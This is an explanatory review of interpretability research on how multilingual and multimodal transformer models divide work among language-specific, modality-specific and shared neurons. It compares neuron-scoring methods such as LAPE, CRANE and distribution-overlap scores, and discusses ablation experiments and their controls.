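# Unimodal, Language-Specific and Shared Neurons in Multimodal and Multilingual Models

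## Neurons, shared weights and four meanings of "separate"

Large language models handle dozens of languages with a single set of weights, and many also process images or sound. Interpretability researchers study how these networks divide that work internally. A language-specific neuron is a unit that responds to one language far more than to others, or that the network needs for one language far more than for others. A unimodal neuron is the equivalent for one modality (a kind of input, such as text, images or audio). A shared neuron serves several languages or modalities. The definition of a language-specific neuron causes many problems because responding to a language and being needed for it are different properties.

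Someone can ask a model in English or Chinese where the Golden Gate Bridge is, or upload a photograph of the bridge and ask which city it shows. The answer is San Francisco each time, but does the network use the same parts to reach it?

Two published results seem to conflict. In 2024 Anthropic described a pattern of activity inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Japanese, Greek, Vietnamese or Russian, and also when the model is shown a picture of it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, ranked the neurons of InstructBLIP, an open model of about 7 billion parameters, by how strongly each one promotes the answer to a factual question, once for text-only questions and once for questions about a picture. The top 1,000 neurons in the two rankings had an overlap of only 0.022, on a scale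 where 1 means identical lists.

These results are compatible. Anthropic studied a direction built from many neurons, while Fu and colleagues studied neurons one at a time. Anthropic's direction tracks whether the bridge is present in the input, which is different from the fact about its location. The two models may also differ in how they take in images.

### Inside the network

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as having two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Each block adds its result to the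 token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the initial vector, or embedding, plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. It is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones.

Representations of different languages and modalities can converge in the residual stream. If the English and the Chinese question produce nearly the same vector at some depth, the feed-forward blocks above that point will process both in nearly the same way, even if the layers below processed them very differently.

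The neurons sit in the feed-forward blocks. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count about 352,000 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion one. Most recent models use a gated design called SwiGLU; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write out what one such neuron does. It has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream is wide, and its activation is

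a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here x is the token's residual-stream vector after normalisation. Each dot product measures how far x points along a weight vector. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the residual stream, so w_gate and w_in determine when the neuron acts and w_out determines what it contributes.

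If the gate product is 2 and the input product is 3, Swish gives 1.76 and the activation is about 5.3. If the input product is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3, so the neuron subtracts w_out instead of adding it. If the gate product is −1 and the input product is 3, the activation is about −0.8, which is small but not zero. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that the neuron is off. Tang and colleagues nevertheless count a neuron as active when its Swish factor is above zero, regardless of the input factor. A neuron's "activation" does not always refer to the same number in different papers.

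A dense network, meaning one without alternative blocks to choose from, computes all of these neurons for every token. The gate in the formula multiplies a value and doesn't direct the Chinese question to particular neurons. Fu and colleagues describe knowledge as taking a vision-dominated pathway and being "re-routed", which in a dense model can only mean that different neurons make the large contributions. Mixture-of-experts models do literally route inputs, using a learned gate to distribute them across alternative sublayers called experts (*Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, 2026).

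### Why one neuron serves several purposes

The pattern Anthropic found is a feature, which is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the input. Such a direction need not line up with a single neuron, and often won't.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was present only rarely, it kept more than two, along directions no longer at right angles, so that one active feature also registered faintly as its neighbours. This interference is small compared with the benefit of storing more features, because rare features seldom occur together and the network's nonlinearity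 can filter out faint signals. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Under superposition, an individual neuron takes part in many features, and researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

A neuron can be "shared" in two senses. If it responds to both Chinese text and photographs of bridges, it may be computing something that both inputs require, or it may just happen to encode two unrelated features. A list of the inputs it responds to isn't always enough to determine which.

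Superposition is also not the only possible cause of polysemanticity. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that multiplies x by y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. The neurons that do this respond to both x and y, even though the network has only two quantities to represent and doesn't need superposition.

If features are spread over neurons, the natural move is to undo the spreading. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the technical paper behind the bridge result, applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation vector x, it computes the strength of each candidate feature and then tries to rebuild x from them:

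f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and d_i is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts all the weights and the constants b_i and c to make the following as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 ‖d_1‖ + f_2 ‖d_2‖ + …)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction of x. The second penalises every active feature, which encourages the model to reconstruct x from only a few. People, or another language model, then label a given f_i by looking at the inputs that make it large.

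The bridge feature comes from the largest of the three autoencoders, which had about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in this autoencoder never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The bridge feature fired on images of the bridge even though Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text alone. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the direction does influence the output. Neither result shows that the feature is necessary for the model to answer "San Francisco" in any of the three forms. Claude 3 Sonnet is also a commercial model, released in March 2024, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed, while most of the experiments in this literature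 use open models of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters.

### Taking a part out

Researchers test what a network depends on by removing parts of it and measuring the harm, a method called ablation. Tang and colleagues ablate a neuron by setting its activation to zero, which is simple but can remove too much. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 2.0 for most languages and rises to 2.5 for French. Setting it to zero removes a baseline that later layers may depend on in every language, so the resulting harm is weak evidence about the neuron's role in French. Setting it to 2.0, its average over the other languages, removes only what was particular to French. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses this second method, called mean ablation.

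Ablation damage is usually measured as the rise in a model's average negative log-likelihood on a test text. This is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69 nats, and one that gives it one tenth scores 2.30. A rise of 0.69 nats therefore means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens has halved. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood.

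### Three ways to build a multimodal model

How much sharing is even possible depends on how the pictures get in.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One encodes images as vectors, the other encodes captions, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. The two encoders have no weights in common, so no neuron in CLIP can process both kinds of input. They share only the space of their output vectors. A neuron in the image encoder may respond to the word "bridge" on a photographed sign, but it receives the word as part of an image.

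Many open models instead start from a trained language model. An image encoder processes the photograph, an adapter (Fu and colleagues call it a projector or Q-Former) converts the output into vectors of the width the language model uses, and the language model processes these alongside the tokens of the question. Developers sometimes freeze the language model and train only the adapter. Every weight in the language model then comes from training on text, even in neurons that respond to images.

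Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, asked whether frozen language models process images and sound with separate subnetworks or with the weights they use for text. For each dataset, they removed the least important 30% or 50% of the weights and compared the surviving sets by intersection over union, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. With Vicuna-7B as the main language model, changing the modality made almost no difference to the overlap. Two sets of questions about images scored 0.69 against each other, and one of them scored 0.67 against audio captioning and 0.65 against plain text captions.

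Those numbers may overstate the overlap. Two random selections would score 0.33 if each kept half the weights, and 0.54 if each kept 70%. The ranking also depends partly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every input. The comparison between 0.69 and 0.65 is therefore better evidence than the level of either score. Shukor and Cord also found that picture and text vectors stayed in clearly different regions of the residual stream, so the same weights can evidently work on quite dissimilar vectors. They left open that a small number of weights might be specific to one modality.

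Some models, such as Meta's Chameleon (2024), learn from text and images together from the start. Both kinds of data shape the same weights throughout training, so the network can develop shared neurons or specialised ones. Separation in such a model would be evidence about what joint training tends to produce. In a frozen model with an adapter, separation may only mean that the adapter produces vectors unlike those of any word.

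### Four claims in one word

With this in hand, "the network uses separate parts for English, Chinese and pictures" can mean any of these:

- Some units respond selectively. They are active for the Chinese question and quiet for the English one.
- Some units are needed selectively. Remove them and the Chinese answer fails while the English answer survives.
- The knowledge is stored apart. The network holds the location of the bridge more than once, and a change to one copy leaves the others as they were.
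- The parts are independent modules. Each performs a function of its own, and can be changed or removed with little effect on the rest.

Selective response doesn't reliably show selective need, though people often infer one from the other. Le and Li (2026) object in *CRANE* that methods based on activation "conflate language preference with functional importance". For example, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* tested two established methods that identify language-specific neurons by how often each neuron is active in each language. In Llama-3.1-8B, both methods assigned some neurons to English, but ablating those neurons did no measurable damage to the model's English.

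English does have neurons of its own in that model. A third method, which compares the full range of activation values, including negative ones, found a different set. Ablating that set raised the negative log-likelihood on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats, which means the probability of the right token fell to less than a quarter of its original value. Counting positive activations can therefore miss neurons that the model needs for English. It can also pick out neurons that respond mostly to English but aren't needed for it, perhaps because other neurons supply the same information.

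Grammar shows a similar asymmetry. According to *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026), Brinkmann and colleagues found in 2025 that ablating a shared unit removes a grammatical concept across many unrelated languages, while ablating a language-specific unit has little effect.

Claims about storage usually start from how models behave. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a benchmark on Philippine heritage sites, found that models retrieve the same geographic fact much more reliably from a site's name than from its photograph. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) reports a similar difficulty more generally. Part of such a gap could come from models failing to recognise the picture. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) controls for this by discarding every image the model misidentifies before comparing the model with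 the text-only language model inside it.

Even a clean gap doesn't prove that a model stores two copies of a fact. The same failures would occur if it stored one copy and retrieved it more reliably for some questions than for others. *PolyFact* (2026), which asks for the same facts in 12 languages, gives some support to the second explanation, since inconsistent answers look more like unreliable access than missing knowledge. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires intervening on the model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) ablated the parameters that support a fact in one task, tested the fact in another, and concluded that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks. Changing the language or modality might also change which parameters support a fact, but that needs its own test.

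Modularity is the strictest of the four meanings. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, treat selective response as only a proxy for it and require a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, and damage to another part does the reverse. The parts need not be sets of neurons. If two computations use separate sets of neurons, rotating the whole activation space can make every neuron take part in both. The computations remain exactly as independent as before, but a search for selective neurons would find none.

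A double dissociation also does not establish what each part does. Suppose one set of neurons is needed only for the Chinese question about the bridge and another only for the English one. Each set might just convert its own language into a form shared by the middle layers, where the network looks up the city. The two sets would then be modules for reading a language, and the fact itself would be stored in one place.

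## Scoring neurons by the languages they respond to

To find language-specific neurons among hundreds of thousands of candidates, researchers need a score they can compute for every neuron at once. Most such scores measure how selectively a neuron responds to particular languages, so a neuron labeled "French" may not be necessary for the model to process French.

### Entropy of activation rates

The best-known score is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through a model and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its Swish factor was above zero. Each neuron then has one activation probability per language. Dividing these by their sum gives shares q_1, q_2 and so on, which add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of the shares:

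LAPE = −(q_1 ln q_1 + q_2 ln q_2 + …)

Suppose a neuron is active on 2% of English tokens, 40% of French tokens and 2% of Chinese tokens. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.44, gives shares of 0.045, 0.909 and 0.045, which have an entropy of about 0.37 nats. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has the maximum entropy, ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. Entropy depends only on proportions, though, so a neuron with probabilities of 0.0002, 0.004 and 0.0002 also scores 0.37, even though it is almost never active. To exclude such neurons, they also required a neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 this cut-off was 0.515, so the French neuron in the example would not have qualified.

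Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in that model, some of which are counted under several languages. Six of the languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 neurons each, while English had only 836. They guessed that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the training data.

The score may be part of the reason. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of tokens in all three languages, with a typical value of 0.5 in English and Chinese and 3 in French. Its activation would identify French text very well, but the three probabilities are equal, so it gets the maximum entropy of 1.10 and LAPE discards it. LAPE can also miss neurons that are mostly inactive in just one language. With seven languages, a neuron that is active on 10% of English tokens and 90% of tokens in the other six scores 1.85, close to the maximum of 1.95, so LAPE won't find such neurons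 even if the model represents English partly by keeping them inactive.

Tang and colleagues also tried averaging the activation values instead of counting the positive ones. The neurons selected this way were less specific to one language, and removing the ones selected for Indonesian also harmed performance in Spanish.

### Ranking texts by activation

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each text. They then tested how well a neuron's average identifies the texts in a given language, such as French.

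Their measure is average precision. To score a neuron for French, they sort all 3,000 texts by its activation, highest first. At each French text, they calculate the fraction of texts so far that are French, then average these fractions. If there were only six texts and the two French ones came first and third, the fractions would be 1 and 2/3, and the average precision 0.83. With 500 French texts out of 3,000, a neuron that ranks them all at the top scores 1, an uninformative neuron scores about 0.17, and one that ranks them all at the bottom scores about 0.09.

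For each language, Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons. The method therefore finds both kinds of neuron that LAPE misses, those that are always active but more strongly active for French and those whose activation drops for French.

In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, any two languages had between 21 and 93 of their 2,000 neurons in common, which is less than 5%. This is weaker evidence that languages use separate neurons than it seems, because the method excludes many shared neurons by design. A neuron that responds equally strongly to French and Spanish gets an average precision of only about 0.5 for either, since about half of the texts that activate it most are in the other language. Overlap doesn't have to mean sharing either, because a neuron whose activation is highest for French and lowest for Chinese is selected for both. French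 and Chinese had the largest overlap, at 93 neurons. Chinese and Japanese had 27, not far above the 18 that two random selections would share.

Kojima and colleagues also use "neuron" more broadly than Tang and colleagues. They count 1.36 million neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, while Tang and colleagues count 352,000, so Kojima and colleagues' lists must include units outside the intermediate feed-forward layer.

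### Labels for a single input

Both methods average over many texts and give each neuron a permanent label. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) instead relabels the neurons for every input. It takes the same question in ten languages and checks which neurons are active at the last token, where the model predicts its answer. A neuron is all-shared if it is active in all ten versions, partial-shared if active in several, specific if active in one, and non-activated if active in none.

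The main model was BLOOMZ-7B. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, about 10% of neurons were all-shared, 10% partial-shared, 3% specific and 77% non-activated. When the model had to name capital cities, fewer neurons were all-shared and more were partial-shared or specific. In the upper layers, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French, so related languages did not reliably share more.

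Almost no neuron kept the same label across all the examples of a task. This is a demanding standard. The capital-city task has 348 examples, so a neuron that had its usual label 99% of the time, independently for each example, would have only a 3% chance of keeping it on all of them. Still, the result shows that a label based on an average can be wrong for a particular input.

Wang and colleagues also compared sets of three, five, seven and nine languages, and found more partial-shared neurons as the number grew. They concluded that more languages encourage more sharing, but at least part of the increase follows from the definitions, because adding a language can turn an all-shared or specific neuron into a partial-shared one but never the reverse.

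They then set each class of neurons to zero. Removing the all-shared neurons cut accuracy on the German version of XNLI from 41.8% to 3.5%, but removing the specific neurons left it at 41.7%. XNLI has three possible answers, so 3.5% is far worse than guessing and suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers. Neurons active in every version of a question may be needed to produce any coherent output, which is different from storing knowledge that the languages share.

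### Steering the output language

The early neuron sets influence which language a model writes in. Kojima and colleagues fixed the selected neurons at their median values for a target language and let the models write without a prompt. Averaged over the six languages, the share of outputs in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M and from 12% to 93% in the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM, but only from 15% to 36% in LLaMA-2 7B. The bottom-ranked neurons, whose activation drops for a language, were important. In BLOOM, fixing only the bottom 1,000 Chinese neurons produced Chinese text 89% of the time, compared with 1% for only the top 1,000.

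LLaMA-2 responded more strongly when it was given a task. Kojima and colleagues asked it to translate English sentences into "a target language" without saying which, and fixing the Spanish neurons raised the share of Spanish outputs from 4% to 77%. When the prompt named German, fixing the Spanish neurons produced Spanish only 1% of the time. Fixing the German neurons under that prompt made the translations worse, lowering their BLEU score, which measures similarity to a reference translation, from 32.8 to 24.4. Only the Chinese neurons clearly overrode the language named in the prompt, turning 96% of the translations requested in Japanese into Chinese.

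Tang and colleagues used steering to stop LLaMA-2 70B from answering in a different language from the question, as it often did. Raising the language-specific neurons to their average value for the right language increased the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. GPT-4's ratings of the answers' quality barely changed, from 4.16 to 4.28 out of 10.

The neurons help to select the output language but don't necessarily contain its grammar or vocabulary. When Kojima and colleagues steered XGLM towards German in the translation task, it tended to write the word "Deutsch".

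### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, replaces the cut-off at zero with a comparison of all the values a neuron takes. It uses the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues, with 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each, and the same number for a neuron's activation, the Swish factor. For each neuron and each language k, a histogram of the activations approximates their probability density p_k(v). The overlap coefficient of two languages k and m is the area that their densities have in common:

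S(k, m) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_m(v)) dv

The overlap between a neuron's activation distributions in two languages is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if the neuron never takes the same value in both languages. Suppose a neuron's activations are low 60% of the time, medium 30% and high 10% on English text, and 10%, 20% and 70% on French text. The smaller percentages at each level are 10%, 20% and 10%, which add up to an overlap of 0.40.

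The next step divides the languages into two groups, which can be done in 63 ways with seven languages. For each division, the method finds the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other. It then chooses the division for which this largest overlap is smallest. By convention, the smaller group becomes the neuron's language set, so a neuron whose activation is high for six languages and low for English counts as an English neuron.

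Finally, the method keeps a neuron only if that largest overlap is below a threshold, set at the 1st percentile of values in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B the threshold was 0.40, as in the example. This left 3,626 of about 458,000 neurons. Of these, 2,972 had one language in their set and 654 had two or three.

The table compares the single-language neurons with those that LAPE finds in the same model. Damage is the rise in negative log-likelihood, in nats, on Wikipedia text in the neurons' language. "Mean" refers to mean ablation.

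| Language | LAPE neurons | Damage (mean) | Overlap neurons | Damage (mean) | Damage (set to zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 188 | 1.466 | 0.011 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| French | 822 | 0.141 | 780 | 1.208 | 0.297 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 616 | 1.843 | 0.165 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 199 | 1.662 | 0.881 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.605 | 0.419 |
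| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 247 | 1.596 | 0.834 |

Mean ablation of the overlap neurons did an average of 1.198 nats of damage to their own language and 0.006 to the others. It also lowered the target language's accuracy on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, while accuracy in the other languages was essentially unchanged. The English result also held in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where ablating the overlap neurons did 1.49 nats of damage to English and ablating the LAPE neurons did 0.23.

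The two scores differ most for English, but the last column complicates this result. Setting the 188 English neurons to zero does almost no damage because zero is close to their normal value on English text. Their average activation is 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other text, and 70% of them have a negative average on English.

Mean ablation gives the later layers values that they would normally receive with another language. Some of the 1.47 nats may come from this false signal rather than from the loss of something the model needs for English. The study's steering experiment fits this reading. Steering the model away from English worked in 75% of cases with the English neurons that have negative averages, compared with 1% for LAPE's English neurons.

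In a control experiment, moving randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations did only 0.013 nats of damage, which rules out the simpler explanation that any shift of this size would be harmful. But random neurons wouldn't add up to a consistent signal for another language, so the control doesn't show whether the harm comes from adding a false signal or losing the original one.

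Chinese shows the opposite pattern, since only 27 neurons are tied to it alone. Another 376, or 93.3% of all neurons tied to Chinese, are also tied to other languages. The largest group, with 232 neurons, combines Chinese and Japanese. Mean ablation of that group did 1.24 nats of damage to Chinese and 0.92 to Japanese. The grouping varies with the model. In Qwen3-4B, which was trained on much more Chinese, English was most often grouped with Chinese instead of French and Spanish.

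### What the counts depend on

LAPE, average precision and the overlap method all set their cut-offs by rank, so they always return some "specific" neurons. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied LAPE to several models and found 3,523 neurons in Llama-2-7B and 4,588 in Llama-3.1-8B. Both totals are 1% of the model's neurons because the method fixes that share, so they can't be used to judge which model is more specialised. Showing that newer models share more neurons across languages would require the same cut-off score for every model, and it isn't obvious what that score should be. When the overlap study loosened its threshold on SmolLM3-3B from the lowest 1.5% to the lowest 5%, the selection grew from 3,885 neurons to 12,444, and disabling the single-language neurons still harmed performance almost only in their own language.

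The choice of languages is just as important. The neuron in the first example has a probability of 0.40 for French and 0.02 each for English and Chinese. Adding Spanish at 0.40 raises the entropy from 0.37 to 0.88, and the "French" neuron becomes a shared one without any change in the model. The Chinese result has the same weakness. Without Japanese in the comparison, the 232 neurons that Chinese shares only with Japanese would count as Chinese, raising the number of Chinese neurons from 27 to about 259. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the languages compared.

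None of these scores separates a language from its script and vocabulary. A neuron that responds to accented letters may appear specific to French when French is compared with English and Chinese. Tang and colleagues found most language-specific neurons close to the input and output of LLaMA-2 70B, where individual tokens matter most. The second layer had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each. Roughly a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which they attributed to shared characters. In one example, they switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese and the model answered in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese, which suggests that at least some of those neurons handle the script.

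Subject matter is a further confounder, because Wikipedia covers different topics in different languages. Namazifard and Galke applied the LAPE formula to texts about six cultures and compared the selected neurons with the language-specific neurons identified using Wikipedia. On average, 56.7% of a culture's neurons were not specific to the associated language, which they interpret as encoding culture separately from language. The other 43.3% were in both sets, so a "Persian" neuron may respond partly to Persian subjects. But their texts for German culture include sentences in German, such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("family is important in my life"). The 56.7% may therefore also reflect how much the selection changes with the kind of text, even within one language.

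Different scores select different neurons, even on the same model and languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE and the overlap method both select only 989 of the same single-language neurons, an intersection over union of 0.15. Ablating the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selects damaged performance in their own language by an average of 0.10 nats, compared with 0.30 nats for the 1,983 that only the overlap method selects.

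The scores also depend on which value is used as the activation. The full product of a gated neuron's two factors is positive about half the time in every language, so there is very little difference between languages for LAPE to measure. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selected neurons by the full product, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in the others fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, and from 274 to 194 for the overlap method.

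## Removing neurons to see which language suffers

Activation scores show which neurons respond to a language. To find out whether the model needs those neurons, researchers remove them and test the model on that language and all the others.

### Reading a damage matrix

The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each set of removed neurons and a column for each language tested. In this invented example, each entry is the increase in negative log-likelihood, in nats.

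| Neurons removed | French text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| French set | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Chinese set | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The French row alone proves little, because the model's French might just be more fragile than its Chinese. Removing almost any neurons would then harm French more. But in the Chinese row the harm falls mostly on Chinese, which rules out this explanation. Together the two rows form a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology, where researchers compare patients with different brain injuries.

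A nat doesn't mean quite the same thing in two languages, since a tokenizer may use one token for a French word and several for a Chinese character. Comparing the entries within each column is therefore useful too. On French text, removing the French set harms the model more than removing the Chinese set does, and the reverse holds on Chinese text, so the example passes both tests.

A matrix with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere shows that the model relies on each set mainly for its own language. It doesn't show what the neurons do, whether French depends only on the French set, or whether the sets are modules. If the values are similar throughout, the languages may share the removed neurons, the researchers may have picked the wrong neurons, or other neurons may compensate for the loss.

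Removing any large group of neurons does some harm, so many studies also remove a random set of the same size and subtract the damage that causes. This comparison can change the conclusion. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) identified units linked to syntax and set them to zero. Zeroing the units in the model's hidden states lowered accuracy, but zeroing random ones lowered it just as much. Zeroing the units in the attention and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random ones.

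Removing an equal number of random neurons is only a partial control, because they may be less active than the chosen ones, in which case zeroing them removes less from the residual stream. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends the stricter control of comparing sets of neurons whose removal damages the model equally overall.

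### CRANE

Le and Li's method, CRANE, selects neurons by their contribution to the output instead of their activity. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a score at the model's output and distributes it backwards over the units that produced it. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and each neuron gets a relevance R for every text.

For each language, CRANE then calculates the kurtosis of the neuron's relevance across many texts:

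kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here μ is the mean of R and σ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts account for most of the variation. A neuron with a relevance of 1 in 1% of texts and 0 in the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, while one with a relevance of 1 in half the texts and 0 in the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. CRANE selects neurons whose kurtosis is high in the target language and low in the others.

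Kurtosis is an indirect way to look for neurons that a language needs. Multiplying all of a neuron's relevance values by 1,000 would leave its kurtosis unchanged, so kurtosis doesn't measure how much the neuron contributes. CRANE would also tend to miss a neuron that contributes steadily to every Chinese text. Le and Li use kurtosis only to find candidates, then use ablation to test whether they matter.

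They set the selected neurons to zero in the base version of LLaMA2-7B and tested it on three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects in English; C-Eval, which does the same in Chinese; and the Vietnamese version of Belebele. They summarised each result in a score called LangSpec-F1. If Δ_target is the drop in accuracy in the target language, Δ_other the largest drop in any other language (counting gains as zero), and S the original accuracy in the target language, then

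precision = Δ_target / (Δ_target + Δ_other)

recall = Δ_target / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Removing CRANE's Vietnamese set, for example, lowered accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English. The set has a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each random set has the same number of neurons as the set for the language named.

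| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
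| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

Le and Li conclude that CRANE isolates language-specific neurons more precisely than activation-based methods do. Removing CRANE's sets does more damage than removing LAPE's, but the damage is not very specific. Removing the Chinese set harms Vietnamese and English more than it harms Chinese, and removing a random set of the same size does about twice as much damage to Chinese. Removing the Vietnamese set does the most damage to Vietnamese, but it lowers English performance almost as much as removing the English set does.

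CRANE's English set looks even less specific to English once guessing is taken into account. All three tests offer four answers per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. LLaMA2-7B starts 20.8 points above that level in English, 9.7 in Chinese and 12.2 in Vietnamese. Removing the English set eliminates 53% of this margin in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese, so by this measure it harms English least. The Vietnamese set is more specific, since removing it lowers Vietnamese to the guessing level and leaves English with about half its margin.

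LangSpec-F1 doesn't show this because a mask can raise its score just by doing more damage, even if the damage isn't specific to one language. A mask that reduced the model to guessing on all three tests would score 0.53 for English, 0.35 for Vietnamese and 0.30 for Chinese. CRANE's English set scores below 0.53.

The LAPE results are also surprising. Removing the Chinese neurons that LAPE identifies lowers the Chinese score by 0.6 points, while removing random neurons lowers it by 3.1. Removing its Vietnamese neurons slightly raises the Vietnamese score. The neurons that respond most selectively to a language seem to matter less for answering multiple-choice questions in that language than neurons picked at random.

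### A nearly diagonal matrix

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, obtained a much cleaner separation. They tested three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, on English, Spanish, Chinese and Python code. For each neuron n and domain d, they averaged the absolute value of the activation, M_d(n), and divided by the sum over all the domains:

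share_d(n) = M_d(n) / (M_1(n) + M_2(n) + …)

A neuron with average activations of 0.1 in English, 0.1 in code, 0.2 in Spanish and 1.6 in Chinese has a Chinese share of 0.80. With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 in each.

Armstrong and colleagues first excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest activity overall, since removing those harms every domain. For each domain, they then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share, about 9,200 neurons in Mistral-7B. They measured the rise in negative log-likelihood on text and subtracted the rise caused by zeroing a random set of the same size.

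Removing a domain's neurons damaged that domain by 1.82 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.19 in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.37 in Mistral-7B, averaged over the four domains. The average damage to the other domains was −0.012, −0.060 and +0.006 nats, respectively. The largest single effect came from removing Mistral-7B's Chinese set, which damaged Chinese by 8.58 nats and English by 0.013.

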